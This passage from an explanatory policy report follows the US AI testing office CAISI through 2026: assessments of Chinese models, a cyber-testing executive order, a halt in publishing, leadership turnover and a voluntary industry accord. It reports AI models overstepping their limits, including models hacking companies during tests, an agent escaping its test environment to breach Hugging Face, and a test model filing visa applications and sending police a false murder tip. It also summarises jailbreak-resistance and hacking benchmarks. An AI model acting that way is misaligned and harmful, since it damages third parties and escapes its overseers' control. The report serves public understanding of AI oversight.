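Kimi's political answers varied greatly by language. They agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that tested the model only in English would miss most of this agreement. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these figures can't be compared directly with the first report's.

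### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The benchmarks explain much of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition math | 99% | 94% | 96% |
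| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

V4 nearly kept up on familiar public tests but fell far behind on the last three. One possible reason is contamination, where a model's training data includes public test questions or close copies of them. Another is that V4 is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

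To turn the scores into a single measure, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI calculates the lag by matching V4 to an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

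The overall ability score gives equal weight to five subject areas. CAISI tested two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, with only one benchmark each, and V4 did badly in both. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. A different but reasonable choice of tests might have given a shorter lag.

CAISI committed to its full set of tests in advance to guard against the complaint that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, but keeping it secret also prevents developers from training on it. The ranking of the models is probably sound, and the eight-month figure is best read as an estimate.

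CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. It reported no security or political-content tests for V4.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI published two more assessments in July 2026, although the administration had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its findings. The first covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on 16 June. CAISI judged it similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The strongest American models remained well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

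GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and none succeeded, though American closed models held out longer against attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent, refusing most openly malicious cyber requests but never refusing in ten exploit-development tasks without obvious malicious framing. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone build a weapon.

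The safeguard comparison was uneven because the American models had their system-level filters on and the Chinese models had none. CAISI tested them this way to match how people would encounter each model, since someone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers gets no filters unless they add them. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of misuse, but a poor way to compare how well the companies trained their models to refuse harmful requests.

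CAISI and UK AISI then jointly tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to small, badly protected organizations where the attacker already has a way in. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about half of the tasks.

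### More than 40 evaluations

When CAISI announced the May 2026 agreements, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. By then it had published three reports on Chinese models. Those reports may not be among the 40, because CAISI gave that figure while describing tests under its agreements with developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has an agreement. If they aren't, the public has seen less of that testing than a comparison of three reports with 40 evaluations suggests.

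The number is hard to interpret in any case, because CAISI did not say what it counted as an evaluation. Forty thorough examinations of new models would be impressive for such a small office, much more so than forty short tests, several of them on versions of the same model.

CAISI has good reasons to keep some results private. A report on an unfixed vulnerability could help attackers, and developers might share less if they expected CAISI to reveal their plans. But those reasons don't justify withholding other information, such as the names of released models that CAISI has tested. In 2024, the old institute published an account of a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

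Outsiders can also check the results for Chinese models far more easily. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro and run the public benchmarks. UK AISI has tested both models with its own cyber tasks. Almost nobody can do the same with an unreleased American model, so the public has to rely on CAISI and the developer for the results of the tests that matter most to the Action Plan's mandate.

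## Who controls the testing now, and who sees the results?

In a June 2026 order, Trump put national-security agencies in charge of assessing how well frontier models can hack. The Action Plan had assigned CAISI to lead that work. Over the next few months, the White House also took more control of CAISI, and CAISI stopped publishing its results. Trump's order is public, but much of the rest of this account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

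### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives three agencies 60 days to design a system for assessing models. They are the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the military's networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. The system has five steps:

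1. The agencies build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
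5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with AI-enabled defense, and Anthropic's decision to share Claude Mythos Preview with about 50 organizations is an obvious precedent. The period of "up to" 30 days has no minimum, and it ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public launch. The order doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage.

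Because the threshold is secret, a company can't work out whether its model is covered. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says industry may assess its own models against the benchmark, but under the order the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nothing requires them to report to Congress or the public.

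The order never names CAISI. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the system. For the decision on a particular model, the NSA's director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department, but the order does not list Commerce or NIST. CAISI's testing agreements with developers continued, so the government now had two ways to examine the same models. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials complained the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

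The NSA is a reasonable candidate because it knows how states attack computer networks and can use secret information that CAISI's civilian staff may not be able to see. CISA and the Treasury are less obvious choices. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

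### Is the review voluntary?

The framework is voluntary on paper. The order calls it that and adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so it is wrong to describe the 30-day window as a compulsory review. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, which Trump rejected out of concern for innovation. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, persuaded Trump to delay the order until the window was shortened.

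Dean Ball complained that voluntary testing had turned into an involuntary approval regime. Nothing in this text supports that, but the government's actions that month lend it some support. On 12 June, before the new system could have been running, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned the bureau of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. A developer can turn down the NSA's review without breaking any rule, but it knows another part of the government can restrict its product within days.

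It is also unclear what happens when the two sides disagree. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the agencies finished testing, or if the developer rejected their proposed fixes. The developer could apparently go ahead, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation.

### Who tests for chemical and biological risks?

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The Action Plan also asked CAISI to lead evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. No public order appears to have moved that work elsewhere, so it presumably remains with CAISI and the agencies that help it. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark through its partnership with CAISI, which suggests that at least some of the work continues.

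This leaves the government with a more detailed procedure for hacking than for weapons that could kill far more people. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under a voluntary agreement, but the developer would have no threshold to ask about and no set period in which to provide access. Hacking was probably the more urgent problem in spring 2026, since Mythos Preview had just shown what models could do. That is a good reason to start with cyber capabilities, but not to limit the procedure to them.

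### The halt in publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Its unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

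The reported reason was national security. Gizmodo ties the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The administration did not publicly explain the decision. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

That explanation is hard to accept in full, because most of CAISI's published work concerned Chinese models that anyone could download, and readers can't learn to hack from a benchmark score. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also came out after the instruction. Perhaps the pause allowed exceptions for foreign models or took some weeks to apply fully.

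Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help outside researchers build better tests. He did not oppose the new order; he praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He also praised the DeepSeek reports, which suited an administration that wants American AI to win customers abroad.

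The pause continued after its reported purpose had been met. The administration finished designing the new tests in August, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News.

### A run of short-lived directors

CAISI had weak leadership during this period. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns to run the office and removed him after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, in a dispute over military use of its models.

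Someone who tests former colleagues' models has a real conflict of interest. But the Action Plan told CAISI to recruit leading AI researchers, and many of them have worked for one of the big developers. Disqualifying people with ties to an out-of-favor company would leave far fewer candidates.

Chris Fall took over the same month and lasted about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, wrote that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). That may be true, but the department doesn't seem to have said so until Fall was leaving. SAN counts him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, although it names only Fall and Burns.

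Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI. He remained head of NIST, a post he had been sworn into on 30 June, so the official whom agencies must consult under the order now also ran CAISI. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still didn't have one by 8 November.

### An unpublished framework

A White House official announced the completed voluntary framework on 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests the next day, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well.

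The companies had just given the government new reasons to worry. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reported that an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These breaches arose from testing rather than criminal misuse. They happened before any public launch, so a government review shortly before release might have come too late.

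The official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also withheld the document and the date on which companies would start using it. On 10 September, more than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still not public.

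Some secrecy makes sense, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the hacking tasks might help attackers. Publishing who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company can dispute a result carries much less risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

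- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team** that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
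- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** that oversees the work and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord is broader than Trump's June order in some ways. It covers biological and chemical dangers, and it applies during training. The summer's incidents suggest that problems can occur that early. The accord also includes Meta, which has not announced a testing agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has such an agreement but was not among the six signatories.

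But none of the four layers is a government test, such as having a government chemist try to get weapons advice out of the model. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. ABC News reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

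The administration's tone soon became firmer. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. On 9 October the Force's leaders said AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and called this "not optional".

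Anthropic had prompted the statement by disclosing that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) obtained the Force's statement and noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that it did not set out any penalties or means of enforcement. The three co-chairs they name are from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon, and none is from Commerce.

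Without a stated legal basis, the demand is hard to enforce in court. A company might obey anyway because of what the government did to Anthropic earlier in the year. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

The new name came from Trump's preferred vocabulary. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

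NIST edited its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, the next day. By 12 October news reports were calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office was therefore probably renamed because of the order, within two weeks of it. No separate public act renaming the office is known, but somebody must have chosen the new name, because simply swapping the terms in the old one would have produced a different name.

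Readers can infer little about the office's work from the change. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses the term for AI in general.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, an unnamed White House official, said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated the report without immediate comment from the White House or Commerce.

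According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the office six months earlier, around April. If so, the White House was helping to run CAISI before the June order, and Cairncross was one of the office's managers when he told it to stop publishing. The halt would then look more like a manager's instruction than one agency silencing another.

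Two former government officials with knowledge of the discussions told AP, in a story dated 8 November, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and instead pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science council.

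The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but not its form. A planned transfer of three senior officials is a bigger step than an informal request to staff, and neither account shows that the transfer took place. No published order moves CAISI out of NIST. Officials from more than one side describe the White House's influence over the office, so that influence is fairly well attested, but the details remain uncertain.

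### Influence or independence?

Being close to the president could help CAISI. Supporters of the move, whom the AP story does not identify, think it could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The office could use the money, since its $10 million allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A warning about a dangerous model would also sooner reach someone who can act on it. Distance from the president had not protected the office in June, when it lost ground to agencies with stronger backing inside the administration.

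Critics fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, told the AP she hoped these institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. An administration in a dispute with a developer could also exaggerate a bad result to justify restricting its models. Outsiders could not easily detect either distortion while the tests and results stay secret.

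The AP compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public. AI test results can be riskier to publish than crash-test ratings, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's software could help a criminal. But the government could still say whether a released model passed without revealing how it ran the test.

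The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, proposes a way to check the results without making them public. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, with candidates including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centers have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

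Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful hacking tool is valuable, but banks and utilities currently can't tell what would qualify them for it.

The proposal would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some time out of a review that may last only 30 days. It would do less about political pressure, because the proposed assessors, while independent of AI companies, work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Brennan Center would go further and have Congress set the standards and decide who is accountable for them. Only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority.
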